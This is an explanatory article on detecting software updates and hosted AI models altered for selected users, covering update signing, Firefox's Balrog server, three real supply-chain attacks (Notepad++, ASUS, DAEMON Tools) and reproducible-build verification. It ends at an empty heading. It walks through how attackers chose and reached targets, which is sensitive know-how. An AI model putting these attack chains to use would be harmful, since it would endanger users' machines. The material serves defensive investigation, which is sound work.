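# Detecting software updates and AI models altered for selected users

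## How software and AI models reach users, and what makes a version targeted

Most programs on a phone or computer update themselves by downloading new versions from the company that makes them. Large AI models mostly stay on the company's servers, and users send them text and get text back over the internet. Either way, the servers respond to each user separately, so whoever controls the servers can give one user something that nobody else gets.

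A targeted update is a software release, or a change to one, that goes only to chosen users. The AI counterpart is a tailored model, a hosted model (one that runs on the provider's servers) whose weights, instructions or routing somebody has changed for chosen users. Weights are the numbers set during training that determine a model's answers. A targeted update leaves a file on the user's disk for an investigator to examine, while a tailored model leaves only its answers.

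### From source code to an installed update

The Firefox browser is a good example because its developer, Mozilla, publishes documentation for its update servers. Engineers write source code on their own machines and merge it into a shared repository. A build then turns the readable code into a binary, the file that the computer runs. Software builds in general may happen on an automated service or on one engineer's laptop, according to *Why it's hard to trust software, but you mostly have to anyway*, an Educated Guesswork post by a former Mozilla engineer.

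The publisher computes a hash of the finished file, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the file changes. An example manifest in Mozilla's *Blobs* lists a Mac update to Firefox 43.0.2 that is 80,329,415 bytes long and has a 128-character hash. The hash is reliable only if the hash function is sound. Halpin (2016) complained in *Updatechain*, a proposal for more secure updates, that many published hashes still came from functions such as MD5, for which people can construct two different files with the same hash. A publisher could then serve two versions and announce one hash that fits both.

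The publisher also adds a digital signature to the file. It creates the signature with a private key that it keeps secret, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The installed program already contains that public key, so it can reject an update signed with a different key. If the first copy was genuine, every later one needs the same publisher's approval.

The update manifest is the file that tells a program what to download. Firefox sends a description of itself to a service called Balrog, which composes a manifest in reply rather than serving the same one to everybody (Mozilla, 2024). One such request, included in Mozilla's bug report *The version set by the Update Pin policy is not respected*, lists the Firefox version (102.0) and exact build, the language (US English), the release channel, the precise Windows version, the processor's instruction set and the memory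 (4,095 megabytes). Balrog discards every rule that does not match the request and keeps the remaining one with the highest priority. That rule points to a release, according to Mozilla's *Database Model*, and the reply lists the release's download address, hash and size.

Many publishers deliver the file through a content distribution network, run by a company such as Cloudflare or Fastly, which stores copies and sends them to users. The program downloads the file, checks it against the manifest and the signature, and installs it, usually with enough privilege to change anything the old version could access.

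A matching hash at this last step shows only that the download agrees with the manifest. In 2026, attackers altered a backup program's manifest to include the hash of their own malicious package, which then passed validation, according to Help Net Security's *AOMEI Backupper servers hijacked for minutes at a time to push backdoor* (2026).

### What a valid signature leaves open

Suppose a publisher signs file A and sends it to 999,999 users, then signs file B and sends it to one other user. Both signatures are valid because the publisher used the same key for both. The user with file B sees a genuine update from the right company, just as everyone else does. A signature does not record how many other files the key has signed or who received them.

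Halpin calls it a targeted attack when different users receive different updates, all correctly signed with the owner's key. *Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability* (2017), a paper on Linux packages, uses the term "targeted backdoors" for correctly signed altered versions that are offered only to the victim. In *Evolving Verifiable Trust*, its 2026 announcement of a public log for its Android apps, Google describes a signature as a "certificate of origin", which does not establish that the publisher meant to release the file. A correctly signed file that the publisher never meant to release can come from a stolen key, an insider or an internal development build.

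A signature prevents people without the signing key from forging an update, but whoever holds the key can still sign an altered version for selected users. A company's assurance that all its updates are signed therefore doesn't show that every user receives the same version.

### From a request to a model's answer

Web applications fall between installed software and hosted models. A browser downloads a fresh copy of the application from the publisher, whereas the provider of a hosted model doesn't send users the program. The user has often logged in before the download, so the publisher knows who is asking when it chooses what to send. Educated Guesswork points out how easy this makes a targeted attack.

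A request to such a model passes through several stages, though providers differ in the order and in which ones they use:

1. The account. The request carries the user's login or key, which determines what the user may use.
2. The router, software that decides which model answers the request.
3. The system prompt, instructions that the provider places before the user's text.
4. The weights, which produce the answer piece by piece.
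5. An adapter, if there is one: a small set of extra weights that changes a shared model's behaviour for the requests that use it.
6. Filters, which inspect the request or the answer and can block it.

Anyone who controls one of these can change what a chosen user gets without changing the other five. A provider can therefore truthfully say that everyone has the same weights and still treat one account differently.

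Companies openly disclose much of the variation between versions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations of one model, with extra safeguards on Fable. Anyone can use Fable, but according to Anthropic's *migration guide*, only approved customers can use Mythos. When a filter declines a request, the response includes a refusal marker and the policy area concerned, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*. A developer can have the service retry a declined Fable 5 request on an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the response then shows that this happened, according to Anthropic's *fable 5 fallback billing guide*.

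But a provider can leave out the trace. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, its documentation, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, described safeguards that would be invisible to users and would act against requests for help with building frontier AI models. The methods included rewriting the prompt, applying steering vectors (adjustments to the model's internal signals while it runs) and fine-tuning a small part of the weights. WinBuzzer (2026) reported that two days after the launch, Anthropic apologised and announced that such requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8.

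The topic of the request triggered the change, not the user's identity, and Anthropic had published the policy, so this was not a tailored model in the sense above. The same methods would work as well with an account number as the trigger. The episode shows that a commercial provider considered silent changes to individual answers practical enough to announce.

### Who can single out a user

The provider has the most direct means of giving selected users a different version, because it holds the signing key, writes the update rules and runs the model. Phone apps are delivered by the app store, so an app's publisher cannot easily choose which customer gets which file. The store's operator can, and on most phones it also wrote the operating system that would check the file.

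An employee may act without the company's knowledge, so firms build controls against this. Balrog, for example, can require several people to approve a change, such as three from the release engineering team and one release manager, and it records who changed what and when. These controls make it harder for an employee to act alone, but they don't prevent a change that the company itself approves.

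An intruder can also deliver an altered version by stealing the signing key or breaking into the servers. With the key, the intruder can produce updates that every installed copy will accept, and may send them to everyone or to a handful of people.

Someone on the network path, such as an internet provider or the operator of a hotel's wifi, has less power, because an update forged without the signing key fails the signature check. They can still keep one user on software with known security flaws by withholding genuine updates or, in a poorly protected system, by offering an old version whose signature is still valid. Update requests can also help them choose a victim. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (2015) warns that an automatic request can amount to a public announcement that the machine still lacks the latest fix.

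Finally, an authority can compel the provider. Halpin wrote during the 2016 dispute between Apple and the FBI, in which the FBI wanted an update, signed with Apple's key, to unlock an iPhone. *Binaries Under Doormats*, by davek, one of the people behind Google's Android announcement, lists secret legal orders alongside insiders and supply-chain attacks as routes to a covert update. The user's machine cannot distinguish a compelled update from one the provider chose to send, because both are signed with the provider's real key and delivered by its real servers.

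All of them need some way to recognise the target. For updates, Halpin says this is typically the IP address, either a single address or a range that covers a region. The Firefox request quoted above contains no name or serial number, but a rule that combined a rare language with an exact build and an exact memory size might match very few machines. Recognising the target is easier when a hosted model has user accounts, because every request identifies the account.

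### Ordinary reasons for a different version

Two users who compare their software will often find a difference, and it is nearly always innocent. In Firefox, for example, Mozilla's update server, Balrog, can offer a new release to a set percentage of automatic update requests, chosen by what Mozilla's documentation calls a "dice roll", and leave the rest on the old version. A request containing "force=1" bypasses this random selection. Files also differ by language and operating system, and there are partner editions, such as one for Yahoo. Some old versions must install an intermediate update before the newest one. By July 2024 Mozilla had nine of these required updates on the release channel, some for all platforms and some for only one. It had also moved users of Windows 7, 8 and 8.1 to a separate edition with long-term support, and had started collecting information about a screen reader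 to avoid sending people who used it versions of Firefox that would crash.

Companies also give users different versions of software through beta tests and through experiments that compare two versions on separate groups to see which works better. Hosted models likewise differ between users because of gradual launches, regional rules and subscription plans.

All these cases use the same machinery as a targeted update. A rule that sends German speakers the German edition works the same way as a rule that sends one person a backdoor, so an investigator has to look at what decides who gets the file. Ordinary variation depends on chance or on a property that any user could share, such as language, and another person with the same settings can get the same file. If two machines with the same version, language, channel and system still hold different files after the rollout has finished, and the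 publisher can't explain why, the difference begins to look like evidence of targeting. Even then, an attacker could disguise a targeted update as a legitimate category, such as a "beta" with one member.

### Two questions that need separate answers

Someone worried about an update usually wants to know both whether they got the same version as other users and whether the version everyone got is harmless.

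Checking that users received the same version doesn't show whether that version is safe. In November 2026 about 2,950 web hosting servers installed the same malicious update to cPGuard, a security product, according to Help Net Security's *Poisoned cPGuard update hits thousands of web hosting servers* (2026). Any two of those customers could have compared files, found them identical and wrongly concluded that they were safe. A version sent to only one customer may also be harmless, such as a special build that fixes that customer's crash.

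The second question is much harder. Firefox has tens of millions of lines of code, and Educated Guesswork estimates that reading them at one second per line would take about a year of uninterrupted work. The reader would also have to spot flaws that the author had disguised as mistakes. A malicious vendor might not even need to add a flaw, since it could leave an accidental one unfixed and exploit it.

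The first question, whether a user received the same file as everyone else, is narrower than the second, and comparing copies can often answer it. The answer matters because an attacker who must give everyone the same file exposes it to every researcher and rival who might examine it. For a hosted model, the first question is whether the provider used the same weights, instructions and routing for this user as for others, and the second is whether that model behaves acceptably.

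### Why a sample of other users is not enough

It may seem that an investigator could answer the first question for everybody by collecting copies from a decent number of users. The arithmetic is against it. Take a program with 1,000,000 users, 12 of whom have received a targeted update. A user picked at random is one of the 12 with probability 0.000012. The chance of finding at least one of them among 1,000 random users is

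1 − (1 − 0.000012)^1000 ≈ 0.012,

or about 1.2%. Almost 99 such investigations in 100 would find nothing, and would find nothing even if every single comparison were perfect.

For a 95% chance, the investigator has to check enough users, n, for 0.999988^n to fall to 0.05. That is ln 0.05 / ln 0.999988, or about 250,000 users, a quarter of everyone who has the program. This formula allows the same person to be checked twice; without repeats, the figure is about 221,000. If the attacker targets only one person, the investigator has to check 950,000 different users.

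Real samples are probably less likely than random ones to include a targeted version. The people who volunteer their files for comparison are disproportionately security researchers, and a careful attacker would avoid targeting them.

Detecting a targeted version therefore requires checking the selected user's own copy. One comparison is enough, however few other users the attacker chose, if the user has a trustworthy record of what everybody else received. With a hosted model, the user has no copy to hand over, so investigators have to run their tests from the account that may have been targeted, because a clean result from their own account doesn't show whether that user received an altered model.

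## Finding where an update was singled out

Comparing a user's copy of an update with everyone else's exposes targeting only if the files differ. They do differ when a server on the delivery path sends a false file to some users and the genuine file to the rest. But attackers can also put a list of targets inside a file that everybody receives. Or they can let everybody install the same program, use it to collect information about each machine, and then send something more to a few of them. A provider could also single out a user at any of these points, for instance under a legal order.

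Investigators have documented a real attack at each point. The evidence depends heavily on the point at which the attackers selected their targets, and a check that would have exposed one of these attacks would have missed another.

### On the delivery path: Notepad++, 2025

Notepad++ is a free text editor that many programmers and system administrators use. Its updater, a separate program called GUP.exe, requests a manifest from the project's website, then downloads and runs the installer listed in the manifest.

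In June 2025 intruders broke into the server that hosted the Notepad++ website. According to the hosting company's account in Help Net Security's *How state-sponsored attackers hijacked Notepad++ updates*, the intruders searched the server specifically for the Notepad++ domain. They lost access on 2 September, after the company updated the server's kernel and firmware. But they kept the credentials for some internal services until 2 December, and could have used them to keep redirecting update requests.

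For a chosen user, the attack went like this:

1. The genuine updater requested a manifest from the website, as usual.
2. The manifest that came back contained the address of a server under the attackers' control.
3. The updater downloaded a file from that server, usually called update.exe, and ran it.
4. In most variants, the file sent the attackers the user's account name and a list of running programs. It then installed a backdoor, a program that gives attackers continuing access to the machine.

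DomainTools' *Lotus Blossom (G0030) and the Notepad++ Supply-Chain Espionage Campaign* (2026), a review of the public evidence, reports that most users kept receiving genuine updates throughout the attack and that the attackers never touched Notepad++'s source code. Tom's Hardware's *Notepad++ update server hijacked in targeted attacks* reports that people who manually downloaded the installer from the official site were also unaffected.

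The attackers didn't need a stolen signing key, because the updater did not properly check what it had downloaded. In a notice of 9 December, Notepad++ (2025) acknowledged the weakness and released version 8.8.9, whose updater verifies the installer's signature and certificate and stops if either check fails. The project had signed its installers with a commercially issued certificate since version 8.8.7, but this gave little protection to people updating automatically while the updater wasn't verifying the signature.

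*The Notepad++ supply chain attack* (2026), a technical analysis by the Russian security company Kaspersky, gives the fullest account of the victims. It identifies about a dozen targeted machines, which belonged to individuals in Vietnam, El Salvador and Australia, a government organisation in the Philippines, a financial organisation in El Salvador and an IT service provider in Vietnam. This is a minimum, because Kaspersky counted only machines in its own monitoring data. Dataminr (2026) reported that another research team, Unit 42, had since found targets in more countries and industries.

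It is less certain how the attackers recognised a target. AISLE's *The Notepad++ Supply Chain Breach* points out that a compromised server could return a false manifest to certain IP addresses, such as those of a target organisation, and a normal one to everyone else. That would fit the list of victims, but it is an inference about what the server could do, and AISLE does not claim to have recovered the rule the attackers used.

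#### How people found it

The first false update in Kaspersky's data dates from late July 2025. The first public report Kaspersky links to the attack came from a user called soft-parsley in *autoupdater and connection temp.sh*, a thread dated 23 October in the feed of the editor's forum. The user had noticed a command, apparently from the automatic updater, that was uploading a text file to a public file-sharing site.

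In *autoupdater and connection temp.sh*, PeterJones replied that the updater didn't use the program named in that command. He also couldn't find another of the reported commands in the updater's source code, so he doubted that a valid installation would behave this way. His reasoning was good, because if the published code can't produce the behaviour, something else is probably running.

soft-parsley then posted the sizes and creation dates of the installed editor, the updater and a supporting library. That is a natural thing to check, but it was unlikely to settle the matter, because the attackers had left the genuine updater in place and used it to launch a separate file. An exact match for all three installed files would have been compatible with the attack.

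In early December the security researcher Kevin Beaumont said he knew of three organisations, all with interests in East Asia, where attackers had got in through Notepad++. He thought someone might be intercepting traffic at an internet provider. In its notice of 9 December, the project also described hijacked traffic and said the exact method was still under investigation. It did not announce until 2 February 2026 that intruders had got into its hosting server. The forum post came just under three months after the first known false update, and the explanation came a little over six months after that update.

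The explanation probably took so long because the victim's machine looks much the same whether someone intercepts the connection or takes over the server. Either way, the genuine updater receives a false address and follows it. Rapid7's *The Chrysalis Backdoor* (2026) describes an investigation of one infected machine. The security company confirmed that the editor ran, then the updater, and then update.exe, which came from an unfamiliar address, but it found no definitive trace of how the attackers had exploited the updater. Investigators needed evidence from the hosting company to find where the redirection happened.

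#### What the target's machine still holds

According to Help Net Security, Beaumont advised looking for network requests from GUP.exe to any domain other than the project's own site and two belonging to GitHub, which hosts the project's downloads. He also suggested looking for unexpected programs launched by the installer and for files named update.exe or AutoUpdater.exe in the user's temporary folder.

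Searching for the hashes of known malicious files is less reliable here than comparing a file's hash with the genuine installer's. Kaspersky found that the attackers changed their method of infection about once a month, and it lists six hashes for the false updater file alone. A search for known hashes would miss any new variant, which would still fail the comparison because its hash differs from the genuine one.

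According to Notepad++, its updater also records failed signature and certificate checks in a file on the user's machine, starting with version 8.9, released on 27 December 2025. A targeted user may therefore have a record of a failed attempt to deliver an altered update.

A lack of reports is very weak evidence that an attack this narrow did not reach a network. WASOC's *NotepadPlusPlus Traffic Hijacking Vulnerability* (2026), an advisory for government agencies in Western Australia, notes that nobody had reported exploitation on their networks. With about a dozen known victims worldwide, one would expect no reports whether or not the agencies had looked carefully.

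### Inside a file sent to everyone: ASUS, 2018

ASUS pre-installs a program called Live Update on most of its computers to update drivers, applications and the low-level software that starts the machine. From June to November 2018, attackers distributed altered copies of Live Update through the company's official update servers. Kaspersky's *Operation ShadowHammer* (2019) reported that the altered copies had valid ASUS signatures.

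The attackers recognised their targets by MAC address, a number that identifies a network adapter. An altered copy worked as follows:

1. It collected the MAC addresses of all the network adapters in the computer.
2. It computed a hash of each address and compared the results with a list of hashes inside the file.
3. If one matched, it contacted the attackers' server, identified the target by the matching hash, and requested a further program to run.
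4. If none matched, it wrote a small settings file called idx.ini, containing dates one week ahead, and did nothing else that the user would notice.

Some addresses were not unique to one computer. One on the list belonged to a virtual network adapter created by VMware, a program for running one computer inside another, and was the same for every user of certain VMware versions. In such cases, the attackers also required a match with the address of the computer's real network card.

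Kaspersky's longer *Operation ShadowHammer* report (2019) describes 230 distinct samples containing 14 different lists of addresses. The shortest list had eight entries and the longest had 307. Together, the lists covered more than 600 addresses, so no single sample contained all the targets.

More than 57,000 Kaspersky users had installed an altered copy. Kaspersky guessed that the worldwide total might exceed a million, while CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2019-007* (2019), from the EU institutions' computer security team, estimated that around 500,000 computers were potentially affected. The 600 target addresses therefore amount to about one for every 800 to 1,700 affected computers.

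#### Why comparing copies would have failed

Suppose a target and a neighbour both downloaded the same variant. Their files were identical, including the list of targets, and had valid signatures. The difference was in their network cards. If they had compared hashes, they would have found a match and might have concluded that nobody had singled out either of them.

Comparing an altered copy with the publisher's own records would have revealed the alteration. On 1 February 2019 ASUS gave Kaspersky an archive of all its Live Update tools from 2018 onwards. None of them contained the malicious code, so an altered copy's hash would not have matched any of theirs.

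A careful investigator could have spotted other oddities on a single machine. The attackers had built their files from an ASUS program dating from March 2015, three years before the attack. They had also used two genuine ASUS certificates, both different from the one on the real updater. But ASUS had signed at least 3,000 legitimate files with those two certificates, so an investigator would have had to know which certificate belonged on this program.

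#### How people found it

As early as June 2018, a Reddit user posted a screenshot of a "critical" ASUS update with no name or version number. Other users in the thread uploaded a file to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus programs. Kaspersky later found that this file wasn't one of the malicious updates. It concluded that the users had probably uploaded the installed Live Update program rather than the file it had downloaded. Another user reported a similar update in September, and an ASUS representative suggested a virus scan.

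Kaspersky's researchers identified an altered copy on 29 January 2019, seven to eight months after the attack began, and the attack became public in March. The company thought the valid signatures were partly responsible for the late discovery. The file's inactivity on almost every machine must have contributed too. A researcher who simply ran it on a test computer would have seen very little, because that computer's address wasn't on the list.

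Once researchers took the file apart, though, they could work out which machines the attackers were targeting. The lists contained hashes of MAC addresses instead of the addresses themselves, but there are few enough possible addresses that a computer can hash candidates until it finds the matches. Kaspersky recovered all of the 600 or so addresses this way and released a tool that let people check their own machines. The Notepad++ victims had nothing comparable, because a false update on one machine doesn't identify the other targets.

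### After installation: DAEMON Tools, 2026

DAEMON Tools is a Windows program for opening disk images, which are files that hold the contents of a disc. Kaspersky (2026) found that installers on the program's official website had contained malicious code since 8 April 2026, even though the installers had valid signatures from the developer, AVB Disc Soft. The report doesn't establish how the attackers got their code into signed files.

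The attackers narrowed down their targets in stages:

1. Anyone who downloaded an affected version got an installer containing the same hidden backdoor.
2. Whenever the computer started, the backdoor sent its name to a server whose web address closely resembled the developer's. The attackers could send back a command to run.
3. On most of the affected machines, they tried to install only a program that collected information. This included the network adapter's MAC address, the computer's name and network domain, its language settings, and lists of running and installed programs.
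4. On about a dozen machines, they tried to install a second backdoor, which could download files and run further commands.
5. At one organisation, an educational institution in Russia, they used the second backdoor to install a third and more elaborate one.

Kaspersky saw thousands of attempts to deliver these programs to its own customers, in more than 100 countries. Its products were protecting those customers, so the figure doesn't measure how many machines the attackers profiled. The dozen machines selected for the second backdoor belonged to government, scientific, manufacturing and retail organisations in Russia, Belarus and Thailand. About 10% of affected systems belonged to organisations, so most people who installed the altered program were private users, and the attackers showed no further interest in them.

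The company concludes with high confidence that the attackers used the collected information to choose their targets. It did not see them choosing, but the evidence is strong. The information collector went to many machines, while the second backdoor went to very few, all in organisations. Some of the commands that delivered the backdoor also contained spelling mistakes that would have stopped it from running, which suggests that a person typed them for individual machines. The ASUS attackers had instead used an automatic comparison to choose targets.

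The criteria for choosing targets are still unknown. They may never have been written down, if somebody simply read through the profiles and picked the interesting ones. An investigator who takes the installer apart can learn that it accepts commands from a server, but not who would receive them.

Kaspersky identified the altered installers in early May, after about a month. The developer then released a clean version, 12.6.0.2445. The quicker discovery may be partly because the attackers did so much on ordinary machines. Every affected computer contacted the attackers' server at startup, and thousands received a command to download another program, which gave security software many more chances to detect the attack. But three cases are too few to establish a pattern, and they include only attacks that were eventually found. An attack on two or three people might remain undiscovered for much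 longer.

### Working back from the evidence

An investigator examining a suspicious machine should start with the file that the updater downloaded, rather than the installed program. The forum user in 2025 and the Reddit users in 2018 looked mainly at what was already installed, but in both cases the malicious code was in a separate file. Such a file may not last long. In the DAEMON Tools attack, some of the commands that delivered further programs ended with an instruction to delete them. If the machine's owner had turned on the relevant logging, records of which program started which, and which addresses they contacted, can remain after the files are gone.

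A downloaded file can be compared with the copies other users received and with the publisher's list of what it released. The false Notepad++ installer would have failed both comparisons. An altered ASUS file would have matched other users' copies of the same variant but not the company's archive. An infected DAEMON Tools installer would probably have passed both, since everybody was getting it from the official website. Kaspersky lists only one hash for each of eight infected installers, which is consistent with all users of a version receiving the same file.

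A public log, in which a publisher records the hash of every release, would make the second comparison possible without the publisher's cooperation at the time. None of these attacks involved such a log, so its effect can only be inferred. The false Notepad++ installer and the altered ASUS files would have had no entry, provided the attackers couldn't add one. If the DAEMON Tools attackers inserted their code before the developer's normal release process finished, the altered installer would have been logged like any other release, and every user's check would have succeeded. Investigators could still have used the log to identify exactly which versions to examine. The log would not have included the programs that the attackers later sent to selected machines, because those were never releases.

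Users can be singled out at more than one point. Most of the false Notepad++ updates sent back information about the machine, so the attackers could have chosen again among the people they had already targeted. An investigator who finds a false installer still has to check what happened after it ran. Likewise, someone whose installer matches everyone else's still has to check whether the program behaves the same way for every user.

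| Point of selection | Do targets and others hold the same file? | Evidence that remains | Would a file comparison show it? | Would a public log show it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery path (Notepad++) | No. Targets received a false installer and others the genuine one. | The download in the temporary folder, records of the updater contacting an unfamiliar address, and evidence from the hosting company | Yes, if the downloaded file survives. Checking only the installed editor and updater could miss it. | Yes. The false installer would have no entry. |
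| Inside a file sent to everyone (ASUS) | Yes, if they received the same variant. | The list of targets inside the file, the unusual certificate, and idx.ini on machines that were not targets | Not between users with the same variant. A comparison with the publisher's archive would show it. | Yes, unless the attackers could add an entry for the altered file. |
| After installation (DAEMON Tools) | Yes for the installer. Only selected machines received the later backdoors. | Network traffic to the attackers' server, records of commands, and any later programs that nobody deleted | Not for the installer. A search for unexpected extra programs might show it. | Not if the altered installer went through the normal release process. The later programs would never appear in the log. |

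## Comparing one user's code with everyone else's

Comparing a suspect file with another copy takes seconds. Most of the work is finding a copy that should be identical and that the same attacker couldn't have altered.

### The procedure for installed software

1. Preserve the file. Copy the downloaded installer and the installed program before anything updates, repairs or deletes them. Many people react to odd behaviour by reinstalling the program, which can destroy the evidence.
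2. Record the version and the source. This means the full build number, release channel, language, operating system and processor type, as well as the download address, the time and the update manifest if it survives.
3. Compute the hash on a different computer, using a current function such as SHA-256. An intruder who controls the suspect machine can make it report a false hash.
4. Obtain the same version through an unrelated account and network. Request the same language, channel and system, because a different edition will have a different hash anyway.
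5. Compare installer with installer, and installed file with installed file.

The fourth step is the easiest to get wrong. If the investigator downloads the second copy over the same office connection, a server that picks its targets by IP address will send the altered file again, and the hashes will match. Logging in with the same account causes the same problem. It is better to ask someone in another city, or ideally two people, to download the file on their own computers. The publisher's website may also list a hash, but the investigator should look it up from an unrelated connection, since a server can alter a web page for one visitor too.

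If two files have the same SHA-256 hash, there is no realistic doubt that they are identical. Different hashes show only that at least one byte differs, so the next step is to compare the files' contents to find what changed. Reproducible Builds (2026), a project that helps people verify programs against their source code, maintains a tool for this called diffoscope.

### Files assembled for one device

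Android apps often cause false alarms because two phones may hold different files for the same release. An app arrives as one or more APKs, archives that contain its code, images and text. The publisher can upload a single bundle to Google's Play Store, which assembles a set of APKs for each kind of phone. Each set has a base APK with most of the app and smaller ones for the phone's processor, screen and language.

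The solution is to compare apps piece by piece. On one phone, the messaging app Signal might consist of a base APK, an APK for a 64-bit ARM processor and another for a high-density screen. Signal's *Update reproducible build script to handle acceptable resource differences*, a change to its published code, includes instructions for users to compare each APK with its counterpart. Comparing two APKs that don't correspond produces a mismatch.

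Some developers doubt that device-specific files can be verified in any useful sense. Stegerman (2024), in *can device-specific binaries ever be considered meaningfully reproducible?*, argued that two friends with different phones could never compare results, so there was no single correct file for independent parties to agree on. Another participant in the discussion replied that well-documented variants just mean more files to check, much as Linux distributions have separate files for different processors.

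The reply is right about detecting a targeted update, as long as several people share each piece. A user with a unique combination of processor, screen and language can compare the base APK with one person's copy and the language APK with another's. A piece that nobody else has, and that no setting on the phone explains, needs a closer look.

Comparing pieces also narrows down what to examine. WalletScrutiny, which checks Bitcoin wallet apps against their published source code, built version 2.1.2 of the Bitkit wallet and compared it with the Play Store release. The base and screen APKs matched, apart from signing data and changes the store was expected to make. Three native libraries (files of machine code) differed in the processor APK. Differences in these files are more serious than a different image, because machine code can do anything the app has permission to do.

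But WalletScrutiny compared the store's copy with its own build, so the result doesn't show whether other users received the same three libraries. If they did, the released app doesn't quite match the published source code, but nobody was singled out. An investigator would need a second user's APK to check.

### Rebuilding a program from its source

When the source code is public, an investigator can also build a reference copy from it, without relying on another user or the publisher's download server. The build must be reproducible, meaning that anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can produce a bit-for-bit identical file. *Reproducible Builds*, an announcement by the privacy app maker Mullvad, adds that the output must not depend on when or where it was built.

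Ordinary builds include a lot of such information. *reproduce.debian.net* (Levsen, 2026), a talk on rebuilding the Linux distribution Debian, lists timestamps and build paths (the names of the folders where the build ran) among the common causes of differences. *Reproducible Builds*, a guide from F-Droid, a catalogue of open-source Android apps, warns about the order in which tools sort files and says that the same version of Google's development tools produces different binaries on a Mac and on Ubuntu Linux.

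Other causes are less obvious. The Firefox build runs the program and uses measurements of its performance to optimise the code, and these measurements vary with the state of the computer, according to Educated Guesswork. Educated Guesswork also describes how Mozilla engineers were surprised to get a different binary after changing only the formatting of a security library's source code. The binary changed because the code included its own line numbers in a few places.

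An independent rebuilder automates the comparison for thousands of programs. For Debian, a service called rebuilderd does the following:

1. It takes a package (an installable program or component) that Debian is currently distributing.
2. It reads a file in which Debian's own build machine recorded the build environment, including the tools it used.
3. It recreates that environment and builds the package again from source.
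4. It compares the result, bit by bit, with the file that Debian distributes.

Step 4 makes the check useful against a compromised build machine. In its May report, Reproducible Builds (2026) contrasts this with the older practice of building a package twice in a test laboratory, which shows that the package can be reproduced but doesn't examine the file that users download. Debian has several rebuilders, and Levsen asks people to set up more so that users don't have to trust him.

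#### How much software passes

According to Nesbitt (2026), in *reproducible builds in language package managers*, 24% of Debian packages were reproducible in the first mass rebuild in September 2013, and 67% were by January 2014. In May 2026 Levsen reported 97.2% for forky, the next stable release, on ordinary PC processors. This was on the stricter test, which compares rebuilt packages with the files Debian distributes, and 512 source packages still failed. For trixie, the release before forky, the figure was 95.6%. Trixie's security updates reached only 82.7%, but just 15 source packages failed, so fixing a few would raise the percentage a lot.

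Since 9 May 2026, Debian's release software has kept packages that fail the reproducible-build check out of the testing branch, from which Debian makes its next release, according to It's FOSS's *In a Big Move to Linux Security, Debian Makes Reproducible Builds Mandatory*. This applies to new packages and ones that used to pass, with some exceptions. Levsen says older packages that never passed can stay for now.

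Python software is much further behind. Reproducible Builds summarises a study by Dietrich, Sun and colleagues of 12,180 popular releases from PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages. With two automated rebuilding tools, only 15.4% and 19.1% of rebuilds were byte-for-byte identical to the published package. When the researchers ignored differences that their rules treat as harmless, 60.2% and 78.9% of the rebuilds made from equivalent source code matched.

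Software can also become harder to rebuild as it ages. In another study in the same summary, Nanni, Malka and colleagues tried to rebuild 18,904 versions of Android apps that F-Droid had already confirmed as reproducible. They built 83%, and 94% of those were still identical, so about 78% of the total passed again. Missing dependencies, the outside components that a program needs, caused most of the failures. Someone investigating a three-year-old update may therefore no longer be able to rebuild it.

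#### What a match proves

If a rebuild matches the file on the user's machine, that file corresponds to the source code the investigator used. An attacker would have had to put any change in the source, where other people could read it. The investigator should still download the source over an unrelated connection and check that others have the same version, because a server could send one visitor different source code too. A corrupted compiler could also hide a change if both builds used it.

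A rebuilder's published result covers the copy on the distributor's server. It applies to a particular user's copy only after that user has compared hashes. Even then, a match doesn't make the program safe, because insecure software is still insecure when it builds reproducibly, as Levsen points out.

A mismatch is weaker evidence, because hundreds of Debian packages fail to reproduce for reasons such as timestamps, and a package can even pass and later fail. One user found that an Arch Linux rebuilder listed the text-search program grep as reproducible when their own rebuild didn't match. Reproducible Builds attributes this to translations that the build process downloads from a remote server. Many well-known programs can't be checked this way. According to Educated Guesswork, Firefox builds were not reproducible in late 2024 and builds of Chromium, the basis for Chrome, did not appear to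 be, although those of the Firefox-based Tor Browser were. For such programs, the investigator has to rely on other users' copies instead.

### Signal on Android and the iPhone problem

Signal lets Android users do the whole check themselves. A user connects the phone to a computer, copies the installed APKs and downloads the source code for the same version. They then build it in Docker, which provides the same isolated build environment on any computer, and run a script called apkdiff.py to compare each installed APK with the matching one they built. Signal's original announcement described this as a few commands and a comparison of one APK.

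The script has become harder to maintain since then. It always had to ignore some differences, such as signing information, but then the Play Store began adding attributes about languages and resources to some of the app's XML files. Signal developer Greyson Parrelli, quoted in Reproducible Builds (2025), said that the script couldn't simply skip these files and that he had been reluctant to complicate it. Signal's eventual fix added 1,736 lines across eight files and removed a sentence from the instructions that had described the script as short and easy to examine.

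This makes the result a little harder to trust. An attacker could try to hide something in any difference the script allows, so a cautious user now has more code to read before accepting the message "APKs match!" A commenter in *Reproducible build of Signal*, a discussion on F-Droid's forum, complained that the app had been reproducible for years in theory but not in practice. Signal says it now tests the process automatically every day, which should reveal breakages sooner, but this test can't check the copy on any particular user's phone.

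The phone's software is another weak point, because it supplies the APKs for comparison. Educated Guesswork notes that Google and the phone's manufacturer control everything a user can inspect the device with. An altered operating system could run one APK and supply a different one for comparison.

davek claims that Apple makes reproducible builds of iPhone apps impossible. He works on Google's competing system, so the claim needs checking. *Measuring While Playing Fair* (Magin, Scherf and colleagues, 2025) reports that Apple encrypts the apps in its store and that a researcher needs a jailbroken device (one with Apple's restrictions removed) to read the unencrypted code. Apple also signs each app again and may remove parts that a particular device doesn't need. Quinn, an Apple support engineer, told a developer that there was no supported way to distinguish these changes from tampering.

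Telegram's *Reproducible Builds for iOS and Android* describes a working but experimental comparison for iPhones. The comparison requires a jailbroken device, about 90 gigabytes of free space and at least an hour and a half to set up. Even a successful result doesn't cover the whole app, because the script can't check the Apple Watch app or five plug-ins that remain encrypted, including ones for notifications and sharing. It also skips several resource files that the App Store processes.

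So davek's claim is too strong. Developers can make an iPhone app reproducible, and outsiders can compare much of it with the store's version. But hardly any users could make this comparison, and it leaves some executable code unchecked. A researcher with a jailbroken spare phone can check only the copy Apple sent to that phone, so a person who may be a target would have to jailbreak their own phone to check their copy. Threema, another messaging company, offers the check on Android and says Apple's restrictions make it difficult on iPhones.

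### Web applications

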